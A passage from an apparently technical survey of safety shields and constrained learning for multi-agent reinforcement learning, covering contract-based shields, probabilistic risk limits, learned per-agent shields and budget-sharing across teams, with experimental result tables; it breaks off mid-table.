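A team may have several certified contracts, and the designer may not know which will yield the highest return. Adalat and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a selector repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, here the contracts. To try a contract, the team trains under that contract's shields for a block of five or ten episodes, and the selector records the average return.

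For each contract, the selector keeps a count N of the blocks it has run and a sum S of their returns. After every block, it multiplies all counts and sums by 0.95, then adds the new result to the contract it has just tried. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest

S/N + β√(ln(1 + T)/N),

where T is the total of all the counts. S/N is the average return, weighted towards recent blocks. The second part is a bonus for contracts with little recent evidence, and β sets its size.

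With a discount of 0.95, T levels off at 20. A contract that the team has used for the last 20 blocks then has a count of about 12.8, which gives it a bonus of 0.5 when β is 1. One that ran for a single block 20 blocks ago has a count of about 0.36 and a bonus of 2.9. The selector will retry the idle contract if its average return is less than 2.4 points lower than the current contract's. Retrying is worthwhile because the policies have improved since then, and a contract that worked badly with the early policies may work better now.

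This selection can help with selfish training. In the experiments, each agent learns from its own rewards, but the selector compares returns for the whole team. It can therefore choose a contract that slightly lowers one agent's return but raises the others' returns by more.

The agents may change contracts only between episodes. Every episode then starts in the winning region of its contract and stays there, so the safety theorem applies to each episode separately. The agents must also all switch together. Suppose one doorway contract gives robot 1 the right of way and another gives it to robot 2. If the team switches from the first to the second but robot 1 misses the message, both robots have the list {0, 1} and can collide. Adalat and colleagues require the agents to agree on the active contract between episodes, so the method still needs some reliable communication then, but not while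 the agents act.

### Why a stricter contract can earn more

The most permissive contract does not necessarily earn the most reward. A longer list of allowed actions gives the agents more to coordinate, and it may include many poor actions while excluding the best one.

At the doorway, {0, 1} × {0} and {0} × {0, 1} are equally permissive, but only the first contains (1,0), the joint action with the highest reward. A stricter contract could require robot 1 always to go and robot 2 always to wait. This allows only the best joint action, so the robots have nothing left to learn, whereas under {0, 1} × {0} robot 1 has to learn that going is worthwhile.

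Adalat and colleagues therefore select contracts by team return instead of by the number of permitted actions. A strict contract can still do harm if it commits the team to the wrong plan, and the selector can detect this only by training the agents under that contract.

### Six small environments

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments with 15 algorithmic variants: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. The two contract variants were independent learners, one based on proximal policy optimization and the other on Q-learning. The table lists the requirement in each environment and the results of the search for contracts.

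| Environment | Learning agents | What must never happen | Ordinary factorised shield exists | Contracts examined | Certified | Stricter than the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | 3 | The runner loses its way back | no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE, a warehouse | 2 | An empty robot keeps blocking one with a requested shelf | no | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |
| Connector, a routing grid | 2 | An agent blocks a route reserved for another | no | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
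| Flatland, a railway | 2 | A train gets into a deadlock | yes | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | An agent tries to load food and fails | yes | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Car Platoon | 2 | A gap shrinks to 0 or grows to 20 | yes | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |

"Factorised" shields here are separate shields for each agent that pass the strict test, not the 2021 shields for regions of a map.

In Connector, an agent that has reserved a cell cannot force a teammate off that cell, so it cannot guarantee on its own that its route stays clear. In RWARE, the blocking robot and the loaded robot may have to choose compatible moves in the same step. No move by the blocking robot is safe against everything the loaded robot might do, so its list of safe moves can become empty.

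The Flatland requirement shows that a designer can sometimes treat a standstill as a safety problem. Two trains that meet on a single track cannot pass each other. This deadlock is a recognisable state, so a shield can enforce "no train is ever deadlocked" as a safety property. A train that avoids deadlock may still never arrive, since it could wait outside the single track forever.

Agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary factorised shields wherever such shields existed. Their rewards approached those of a shielded central policy choosing actions for the whole team. Adalat and colleagues report the returns as learning curves, averaged over three runs of a million steps each, and give no table of final values. The result is encouraging, but three runs are few for judging how reliable the differences are.

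The 15 variants compared also leave out the most relevant competitors, which are the 2022 splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues and the ordered promises of Brorholt and colleagues. In RWARE and Connector, the only shielded alternative to contracts was the central policy, and in Pressure Plate the shielded runner had to stay out of the doors. These three environments have no factorised shields because the strict test is too strict for them. The splitting algorithm might still have worked, since it starts from a central shield and doesn't use that test.

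### How much choice did the selector have?

The search limits nested formulas to a depth of two, which allows promises such as "always p" or "p at the next step". It tries contracts in a fixed order, with "always" promises before "next" promises. In five of the six environments, the number of contracts examined is one more than the search's limit, so the search probably stopped before it ran out of candidates. In RWARE, it examined 1,369 contracts, far below the limit. That number is 37 × 37, which would be 37 possible obligations for each of two robots. Five robots with 37 obligations each would have more than 69 million possible contracts.

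Pressure Plate involved hardly any search. Adalat and colleagues set its limit to one contract, and they appear to have supplied that contract by hand, since the runner's obligation has more nested parts than the depth limit would normally allow. No other contract was certified, so the selector had no alternatives to compare.

Most of the other certified contracts may produce identical lists. Every certified contract's obligations imply the requirement, so the contract is at least as strict as the requirement. If it is not stricter, it is equivalent. Equivalent contracts allow the same safe rectangles, and the fixed tie-breaking rule picks the same one from them.

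If the last column of the table counts every stricter contract, the 390 certified contracts for Level-Based Foraging contain only two different shields, and the 16 for RWARE contain only one. Adalat and colleagues describe the foraging library as small. If RWARE has only one shield, its improvement would come from checking the robots' lists together, with no extra promise and no help from the selector.

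### Optimal if the right contract is there

Adalat and colleagues prove that the best policy allowed by any certified contract is also the best safe policy overall, if some contract in the library allows the best safe policy. The proof is that every policy allowed by a certified contract is safe, so none can earn more reward than the best safe policy, and by assumption one of the contracts allows that policy.

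The theorem shows that the method does not rule out optimal behaviour in principle, but it doesn't help a designer find the right contract. Adalat and colleagues give one case in which the condition is certain to hold, which is when a contract's lists allow only the optimal action in every state the team can reach. A designer would already need to know the optimal policy to write such a contract. Less restrictive contracts, such as the doorway contract that lets robot 1 choose, can also satisfy the condition, but in a large task nobody can tell in advance whether the library contains one.

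Learning might not find the best policy even if the library allows it. The agents learn at the same time, which makes learning unstable, and Adalat and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for the selector. The selector also cannot separate the quality of a contract from how well trained the agents are when it is tried, because the first contracts run with almost untrained policies and later ones benefit from the training in between.

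The bonus for neglected contracts partly corrects this, but in Level-Based Foraging the experimenters set β to 0 to avoid returning to contracts with low rewards. Discounting shrinks S and N by the same factor, so a contract's average doesn't change while it is idle. With β at 0, a contract that did badly in its first five episodes is tried again only if the current contract's average falls below that early average.

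### Can each agent work out its own list?

The safety theorem assumes that every agent follows its current list of allowed actions, or "mask", which depends on the state of the whole product. Adalat and colleagues therefore require that each agent can compute its mask from the active contract and its own observations so far, a condition they call local mask identifiability.

If all agents see the full state, the condition holds automatically, because each agent can update all the automata itself and look up the result. With partial observations the condition can fail, and the two certification tests do not check whether it holds.

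In the earlier example with actions a and b, agent 2 cannot tell the two states apart. The method might choose {a} × {a} for the first state and {a} × {b} for the second. Both rectangles are safe, so the contract can be certified, but agent 2 doesn't know which list applies. The tie-breaking rule depends only on the size and order of the lists, not on whether agent 2 can follow them.

The solver that Melcer and colleagues used in 2024 chooses the rectangles for all states together for this reason. Yang and Yoshida instead have each agent track every state that fits its observations. Contract shielding would need a similar addition for agents that cannot see enough, such as the robots in RWARE, whose sensors reach only one cell. Adalat and colleagues let an agent recover its list from extra information, but a real robot would need some way to get that information.

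### The size of the team comes back before training

The local lists take little computation to use. In Flatland, training with contracts took 1.04 hours, compared with 1.06 hours for the same algorithm with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the contract library, which accounts for most of the method's extra computation.

Certification examines the global state, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as it can for a central shield. The method must also repeat this computation for every candidate that passes the first test. An obligation of the form "always p" adds little, because its automaton has only one state that isn't bad, but obligations that depend on past events multiply the number of states further.

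The experiments were small enough to avoid this problem. In the platoon, Adalat and colleagues limited speeds to between 0 and 2 and gaps to less than 20. Cars that start at speed 0 or 2 can only travel at those two speeds, because their accelerations are −2, 0 or 2. Three cars therefore have 2³ × 19² = 2,888 safe combinations of speeds and gaps. The three-car version by Brorholt and colleagues has about 162 million states. Their ordered method also handled ten cars, whereas no experiment with contracts had more than three learning agents.

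Ideally, each agent could be checked in a small local model while still relying on the others. *VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) outlines something similar for panels of reasoning agents. The method checks that each agent keeps its guarantee if the messages it receives meet agreed conditions, that all the agents' guarantees together ensure those conditions, and that the guarantees together keep the panel's conclusions consistent. The first two checks alone would be circular, like the routers' descriptions, so the argument uses induction over synchronized rounds. Its guarantees therefore do not cover agents that update at different times. The paper mainly presents a system design and does not give a complete formal proof.

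The guarantee from a certified contract also depends on the accuracy of its model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that is within budget according to the system's records, although the service has charged additional fees. In Pressure Plate, the corresponding error would be a door that jams while its holder stands on the plate, trapping the runner even though the holder keeps its promise. If jamming is possible, the model has to include it, and the contract may then fail certification no matter how rarely doors jam.

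Adalat and colleagues leave quantitative and probabilistic obligations to future work, along with ways to find good contracts without listing them all. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, had already developed contracts for requirements that a system can satisfy to different degrees. Their contracts describe how the agents must coordinate to achieve the best possible value, whatever the external environment does.

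## Limits on risk and shields learned from data, 2025 to 2026

If a door can jam, however rarely, while its holder stands on the plate, the only way to guarantee that the runner is never trapped is to keep it out. A designer who wants the runner to get through has to accept some chance that it will be trapped, and can try to limit that chance. This requires a model with reliable probabilities, and many environments have no model at all. Without a model, agents can learn a shield or a cautious policy from experience, but that experience has to include some accidents.

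### A limit on the probability of an accident

Heck and colleagues (May 2026) define probabilistic safety as a limit ν on the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state:

Pr(the run reaches a bad state) ≤ ν.

With ν = 0, this is the classical requirement. With ν = 0.1, up to one run in ten may end in an accident. The limit covers the whole run, so small risks add up. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has an accident in about 63% of runs.

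Many probabilistic shields judge each action separately. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical rule, which allows an action if the agent could still stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. Suppose the risk limit is 10% and an agent makes two choices in a row, each between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. With θ = 0.1, the rule allows both risky actions, because the agent could always choose safe actions afterwards. If the agent takes both, its total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

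Forbidding just one of the two risky actions is enough to keep the risk at 10%. One lookup table could forbid the first action and another the second. A table that allowed everything either of them allows would permit both actions and raise the risk back to 19%, so no single most permissive lookup table exists.

A shield with memory can do better by allowing the second risk only if the agent declined the first. This works as long as the agent does not choose at random, but agents in training usually do. Suppose the agent flips a coin to decide whether to take the first risk, which adds 5% to its total risk. If it then takes the second risk only after taking the first, the total is 9.5%. If it takes the second only after declining the first, the total is 10%. If it takes the second in both cases, the total is 14.5%. The shield observes only the agent's choices in this run, so it cannot determine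 what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

### Why safety and full permissiveness conflict

Heck and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution if the shield must guarantee both strong safety and strong permissiveness. Strong safety means that every shielded policy stays within the limit. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that was already within the limit.

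In their counterexample, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The probability of an accident may be at most 50%. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one of the rooms is therefore safe, while a policy that picks it in both always has an accident.

Suppose a shield has both guarantees and the agent picks the fatal action in room 1. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that is safe because it would have been harmless in room 2. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action in room 2, which interferes with a policy that is fatal only there. Either way, one of the guarantees fails. Adding a random step at the start extends the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 100%.

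In the doorway example, two safe sets of permissions also became unsafe when merged, because each robot acted without information about what the other would choose. Here there is only one agent, but the shield has no information about what that agent would do in the room it did not enter.

### Shields that keep one guarantee

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that chance did not lead it to. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added. Each choice adds its extra risk compared with the safest choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows the agent's choices until the total exceeds ν minus the lowest risk any policy could achieve. In the two-room example, the fatal action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room, so the shield allows it in both. The shield never interferes with a safe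 policy, but it can let an unsafe one through.

The pessimistic shield uses the worst case for everything it did not observe, and allows a risky choice only after the agent has been cautious enough to offset the risk. It blocks the fatal action in both rooms. This keeps every policy within the limit, but in the experiments the shield was about as restrictive as a classical one.

Between the two lie what Heck and colleagues call saturated shields. A saturated shield is safe, and it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One such shield permits the fatal action only in room 1, another only in room 2. A third could let the agent choose it with a probability of up to 30% in room 1 and 70% in room 2. The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists but has no general algorithm for computing one, so it approaches one step by step:

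1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from a log of the agent's behaviour, together with the history that led to it.
3. Calculate the highest risk of any policy the shield would permit if it also allowed this choice.
4. Add the choice if that risk is within the limit, and go on to the next one.

The order matters because a useless risk allowed early can leave no room for a useful one. The offline version works from an existing log. The online version starts without data, blocks each new risky choice the first time, and decides after the episode whether to allow it in future.

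The online shield has to wait until the end of the episode to update itself. If it updated immediately, it could allow an agent to take the fatal action in room 1 and, in another run, allow the same agent to take it in room 2. Each update would look safe, but the policy would lead to an accident every time.

### How much freedom the limit buys

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power-management task. The table shows the results for agents that maximise reward and ignore safety, with the risk limit set at 20%. Each cell gives the share of choices the shield allowed, with the probability of an accident in brackets. The per-action shield blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a fixed amount.

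| Task | No shield | Classical | Per-action | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100% (12.5%) | 2.0% (0%) | 73.5% (12.5%) | 93.6% (12.5%) | 96.8% (12.5%) |
| Power management | 100% (47.9%) | 77.1% (0%) | 100% (47.9%) | 87.0% (6.2%) | 90.8% (9.7%) |
| Drone, smaller model | 100% (24.0%) | 20.7% (0%) | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) | 65.6% (20.0%) |
| Drone, larger model | 100% (91.2%) | 16.0% (0%) | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) | 74.3% (20.0%) |

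In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without a shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its choices. The per-action shield failed to keep risk within the limit in two of the four tasks. In the larger drone task, it allowed more choices than the new shields did and stayed within the limit, but without any guarantee in advance that it would.

The online shield was nearly as permissive as the offline one, so a designer does not need to collect data before using it. It was slower than the classical shield but handled at least 700 checks a second. The comparison counts permitted choices, though, and permitting more choices does not necessarily increase an agent's reward.

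The limit applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 20%, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes could have about 200 accidents. The probabilities in the model also have to be right. If a door jams twice as often as the model predicts, the risk can exceed the limit despite the shield.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes an upper bound on the risk and keeps the risk within a chosen probability during training, but the safety-relevant part of the dynamics must be known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a learned model that gives a range for each transition probability. Its shield has no memory, so the agent may still reach states where the guarantee fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) summarises probabilistic logic shields, which make unsafe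 actions less likely in proportion to their estimated risk.

### Dividing a risk budget among a team

Heck and colleagues consider a single decision-maker, and the following extension to a team does not come from their paper. Suppose ten agents each have a shield that limits their own risk of an accident to 1% per run. If the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

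If accidents are not independent, the team's risk can be as high as 10%, the sum of the individual risks. This happens if no two agents ever have an accident in the same run. A designer with a team limit of 10% can therefore give each agent a budget of 1% without knowing how the accidents are related. Assuming independence would raise each budget only to about 1.05%.

If the agents cannot communicate, each needs a fixed risk budget before they start. An agent alone in an empty corner may use none of its 1%, while one in a crowded aisle could put 3% to good use. Separate shields cannot transfer the unused risk between agents as a central shield could. The designer can instead give the agent in the aisle a larger share at the start, as long as the shares still add up to 10%.

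An accident that involves two agents is harder to assign to either of them. The robots at the doorway collide only if both go. If they decide independently and go with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they collide with probability p₁p₂. To keep this at 1%, the designer could let each robot go 10% of the time, or let robot 1 always go and robot 2 go 1% of the time. Neither pair of limits allows everything the other does, so again no single choice is the most permissive.

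This calculation fails if the decisions are not independent. If both robots go whenever they see the same light, and the light is on 10% of the time, each keeps to its limit of 10% but they collide in 10% of runs. A separate budget is therefore safe only if it holds whatever the other agents may do, or if there are guarantees about how the others randomise.

### Learning a shield for each agent

Without a model, nobody can calculate these probabilities in advance. Melcer writes that violations can then be prevented only on a "best-effort basis". In May 2025, Melcer and colleagues presented a method that uses experience to learn a substitute for both the model and the safety property. After each joint action, the agents receive a signal indicating whether the action caused a violation, and a neural network learns to predict this signal.

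A network that judged only joint actions would not be enough, because the agents would have to search through all the combinations and agree on one. The method therefore learns a score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1 for each agent's own action in state s. An action goes on the agent's list if its score is above 0.5. During training, the method combines the scores into a joint score:

F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

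D is another learned function, which takes the whole joint action as input. Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0 for unsafe ones. Training uses the actions of all the agents, but afterwards each agent needs only its own scores and the current state.

The doorway shows why D is necessary. Suppose both of robot 1's actions have a score of 1, while robot 2 has a score of 1 for waiting and 0 for going:

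| Joint action | Correct score | Lower of the two robots' scores | D | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint action (0,1) is safe but lies outside the rectangle {0, 1} × {0}. Without D, the network could score it correctly only by raising robot 2's score for going, which would also raise the score of the collision. D lets the network learn the L-shaped set of safe joint actions while the robots' lists form a rectangle inside it.

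The network could also rely entirely on D and leave each agent with a single action. To encourage longer lists, Melcer and colleagues add a small penalty when D is high for a joint action that the lists already allow.

### What the learned shield guarantees

The method divides each agent's raw scores by the largest of them. Whatever the network learns, at least one action therefore has a score of exactly 1, so no agent's list is ever empty.

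Safety depends on what the network has learned. The joint score is never lower than the lowest individual score, so if an unsafe joint action has a joint score below 0.5, at least one agent's score is also below 0.5, and that agent's list excludes its part of the action. Melcer and colleagues prove that the lists are safe if the joint score matches the true safety signal. They do not prove that training achieves this, and a single unsafe joint action scored too high could cause a collision. The safety theorem for Qin and colleagues' neural barrier certificates also depends on conditions that the trained network may not meet.

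The proof also assumes that every state has at least one safe joint action. This excludes the car that approaches a wall at speed 2, where the dangerous decision comes one step before the crash. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn to treat actions as unsafe if they lead to states with no safe joint action. The method also requires every agent to see the full state, so it does not yet cover agents with different observations.

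### Fewer collisions, and sometimes more reward

Melcer and colleagues tested the learned shield in ten trials each on a navigation grid and two kitchens from the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two cooks work in a space of two by three or three by three cells. They compared it with ordinary MAPPO and with MAPPO plus a large fixed penalty for collisions. With the shield, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in all three settings.

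On the grid, the shielded agents also earned more reward than the others. Each step carried a small penalty and a collision ended the episode, so the agents first learned to crash into each other immediately. The shield soon ruled this out and forced them to look for a better strategy, whereas the other agents had to find the route to their goals by chance.

Unshielded cooks kept colliding late into training when collisions carried no penalty, and they failed to learn anything useful when the penalty was large. The shielded cooks earned nearly as much reward as the unshielded ones, and Melcer and colleagues think the small difference may come from a shield that is slightly too cautious.

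Observing no collisions does not guarantee that the collision rate is zero. A trained team that completed 1,000 independent episodes without a collision could plausibly still have a true collision rate as high as 0.3%. The agents also had to collide during training to learn what a collision was, which matters if they are real robots.

Learning the shield alongside the policy also made training less stable. MAPPO could make one action about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next most likely action. If the shield then learned to forbid that action, numerical errors followed. To prevent this, Melcer and colleagues had to stop training from widening such gaps beyond a fixed size. The usual convergence guarantee assumes a fixed shield, so it does not fully apply when the shield keeps changing.

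### Penalties that adjust themselves

Constrained multi-agent learning gives the team a cost for unsafe events and searches for policies that maximize expected reward while keeping the expected cost per episode within a limit d. It does not block any actions. If the cost is 1 for an episode with an accident and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of an accident. The requirement is then the same as probabilistic safety, which a shield enforces on every policy. Constrained learning instead tries to find one policy that meets it.

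The usual approach subtracts β times the cost from the reward and adjusts β during training:

β ← max(0, β + α(C − d)),

where C is the measured cost and α is a small step size. The penalty grows while the team exceeds the limit and shrinks when it is below it, so the designer does not have to guess the right size beforehand. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds such a penalty to MAPPO. Another common method, MACPO, instead limits the predicted cost each time it updates an agent's policy.

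In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams mostly on simulated episodes from a learned model of the environment. In one StarCraft battle, a team of eight soldiers fought eight opponents. The cost was the number of soldiers the team lost, plus the number that survived if any enemies remained, and the limit was zero.

| Weight β on cost | Average cost | Battles won |
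|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted during training, 0.54 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

The self-adjusting penalty cut the cost by more than half, though a fixed weight of 1 did slightly better. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat and lost every battle, much as the penalty had kept the cooks from learning.

Shmueli and Shperberg's method had a lower cost than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and limit after the same amount of experience, but it met only 5 of the 12 limits above zero. The learned model also tended to underestimate costs, by about a third in two tasks, so they adjust β using costs from real episodes.

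### Who pays for a shared violation?

In a team, the safety penalty often depends on what all the agents do, and giving each agent the same penalty can train the wrong behaviour. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) give the example of three robots pushing a shared load towards an obstacle. One of them should push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all change direction and get stuck.

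Their method first measures how deeply the load overlaps the obstacle at the worst moment of the episode. It then calculates how much a small change in each robot's action would have changed this overlap, and divides the penalty among the robots in proportion. This requires a simulator that can calculate these effects, although repeated runs could also estimate them. The division accounts for how strongly each robot influenced the violation, but not whether the robot made the violation better or worse, so a robot that was steering away could receive a large share of the penalty.

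The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the load never touched an obstacle. The figures in brackets are for episodes in which it also reached the goal.

| Obstacles | MAPPO, no constraint | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 (8.8) | 9.1 (0.0) | 33.4 (7.0) | 82.0 (35.6) |
| 2 | 4.5 (2.5) | 8.0 (0.0) | 22.8 (4.5) | 55.4 (16.2) |
| 3 | 2.6 (1.0) | 7.5 (0.0) | 21.2 (2.2) | 17.4 (3.5) |

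Dividing the penalty clearly helped with one or two obstacles. With three, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact slightly more often than the method that divides the penalty, and every method failed in most episodes. Even in the easiest setting, the best method let the load hit the obstacle in 18% of episodes. Zheng and colleagues note that practical updates of this kind do not guarantee safety on every run.

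### A low average can hide a terrible episode

Suppose the limit on the average cost is 25. A team with a cost of 25 in every episode meets it exactly, and so does a team with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth. When costs cannot be negative, the limit restricts how often bad episodes happen, since at most a quarter of all episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, but it does not cap the cost of any single episode.

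The average can also exceed the limit during training. In a task where agents jointly controlled a simulated four-legged robot, Shmueli and Shperberg set a limit of 25 on the cost of moving too fast. The average cost reached 83 before falling to 17.4 by the end. They prove that the long-run average meets the limit as long as β does not keep growing in proportion to the number of updates, but state that this proof does not limit how many episodes can violate the limit.

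Counting violations separately reveals the problem. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), for example, counts an episode as a violation if it breaks a safety constraint even once, however low its total cost.

In theory, if costs are never negative, limiting their average to zero ensures that almost every episode has zero cost. But in the StarCraft battles, no method met a zero-casualty limit with the standard amount of training experience. With up to 50 times as much, only MAPPO-Lagrangian met it, and only in one of the twelve battles.

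## Teams with unshielded, self-interested or language-model agents, 2020 to 2026

Shields and self-adjusting penalties both assume that one designer controls every agent. But a warehouse robot may share its aisles with another company's machines, which may have no shields. The robot's designer can treat those machines as opponents in the safety game, but this can be very restrictive. If robot 2 at the doorway has no shield, the only safe list for robot 1 is {0}, so it never gets through. To let robot 1 through safely, the designer needs some reason to expect robot 2 to wait.

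### Using the time between decisions

In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) shielded a single agent that moves among others it cannot control. In their factory example, a service robot inspects machines while transporters carry parts through the same narrow corridors. The robot makes decisions only at corners and crossings. While it drives down a corridor, its shield calculates the risk of each option at the next crossing.

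The designer supplies a model of every other agent, which gives the probability of each choice it could make at each crossing. Whenever the robot enters a corridor, the shield does the following:

1. It builds a small model of everything that could happen until the robot reaches the next crossing, and for h steps after that.
2. For each corridor the robot could take next, it calculates the probability of a collision, assuming that the robot makes the safest choice at every later crossing.
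3. It allows a corridor if δ times its risk is no higher than the risk of the safest corridor.

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. Suppose three corridors have collision risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4% and blocks only the third corridor. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest. The robot always has at least one option, but the rule sets no upper limit on risk, so the shield allows the safest corridor even if its risk is 60%.

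Each risk is an average over the places where the other agents might be when the robot arrives. Suppose a transporter turns left with 90% probability and right otherwise, and the robot would hit it by turning the same way. Turning right then has a risk of 10%, which becomes 100% if the transporter turns right. The shield can recalculate after it observes the transporter's turn, but only if enough time is left before the robot reaches the crossing.

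### How far ahead a shield can look in time

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each player tries to eat five apples without crashing. The shield looked ahead by different numbers of steps:

| Steps ahead | Average computing time | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 20 | under 1 s | about 3 s |
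| close to 30 | more than 10 s | minutes |

Computing a shield in advance for a similar map took about six hours, even though that shield looked only ten steps ahead. The online version saves this time by examining only the situations the agent is about to meet.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version of the paper, that they cannot guarantee a maximum computing time. The agent must therefore be able to wait for the shield to finish, which a service robot can usually do but a car at speed may not be able to. Each extra opponent also multiplies the number of states, by up to 10³ for a snake of length 10 that can reach three crossings within the lookahead. The experiments had only one opponent.

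With a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with its shield on, while a snake that trained and played without a shield won 54.

For the 2022 version, Könighofer and colleagues trained neural-network players that earned a high reward for winning, even by cutting off the opponent. During training, some players also received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked. The researchers then tested each player in 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

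| Shield during training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Blocks risks above 1%, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Blocks risks above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four players did about equally well with the shield on, but without it, the players that had trained with a shield won less often, much as Melcer and colleagues found for teams. Penalties reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the danger is harder to learn because a blocked action may come several steps before the crash it could cause.

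The other agents may also stop behaving as the model predicts. Suppose a transporter enters the robot's corridor on 1% of its trips, and the shield therefore lets the robot use it. After a software update, the transporter enters on half its trips, but the shield still calculates the risk from the 1% figure. A shield that treated the transporter as an opponent would forbid the corridor in both cases. Könighofer and colleagues leave out agents that deliberately cooperate with the robot or work against it, because their behaviour is harder to model.

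### Making unsafe actions less likely

Learning agents change their behaviour in response to rewards, so a shield on one agent might also affect what the others learn. Chatterji and Acar (2024) tested this in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a framework called shielded multi-agent reinforcement learning (SMARL). The latest version of the paper is from August 2025.

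Each agent can have its own probabilistic logic shield, a short program that combines rules with uncertain facts. For each action a in state s, the program calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that the action is safe. It then changes the agent's policy π to

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s) is the probability that the agent acts safely under π. Riskier actions become less likely, but only one that is certain to be unsafe disappears completely.

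Suppose both robots at the doorway go half the time. Going is safe with probability 1/2 and waiting is always safe, so P(safe | s) is 3/4. Each shield lowers the probability of going from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3. The probability of a collision falls from 1/4 to 1/9, but over ten meetings the robots still have a 69% chance of colliding at least once.

Chatterji and Acar prove that a shielded policy is, in expectation, at least as safe as the original, as judged by each agent's own shield. They note that this does not guarantee safety at every step. They also claim that shielding makes a policy strictly safer whenever the original policy violates the shield's rules. This claim fails if all the available actions are equally risky, because the shielding formula then leaves the policy unchanged.

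The shield also affects learning. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. SMARL trains this estimate by minimising the average of

(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² − α log P⁺(safe | s).

The squared part is the usual error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward r and the next state s′. The rest is a penalty with weight α. P⁺(safe | s) is the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. The penalty is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Chatterji and Acar add a similar penalty to proximal policy optimization.

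Q-learning with this penalty provably converges to the best safe policy if the shield has perfect information and the agent stores its estimates in a table. In that case, every action is certainly safe or certainly unsafe, so the penalty vanishes and the agent learns among the safe actions. The proof covers a Markov decision process with one learner, so it does not show whether several agents learning at once will converge.

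### Choosing which habit a group learns

Chatterji and Acar use "safe" for any behaviour that follows the designer's rules, including social norms. One of their tests is the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Two stag hunters earn a large reward, a lone stag hunter receives a penalty, and a hare always brings a small reward. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

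Unshielded players learned to hunt hare and earned about 2 points per round, while players whose shields forbade hunting hare earned 5. The shield left these players only one action, so they had nothing to learn, and the designer had in effect chosen the equilibrium.

In a version on a 5-by-5 grid, two agents could harvest plants alone or catch a stag together. A weak shield encouraged cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, while a strong one encouraged it wherever they were. The table gives averages per episode.

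| Shields | Plants harvested | Stags caught | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward | Safety according to the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 | – |
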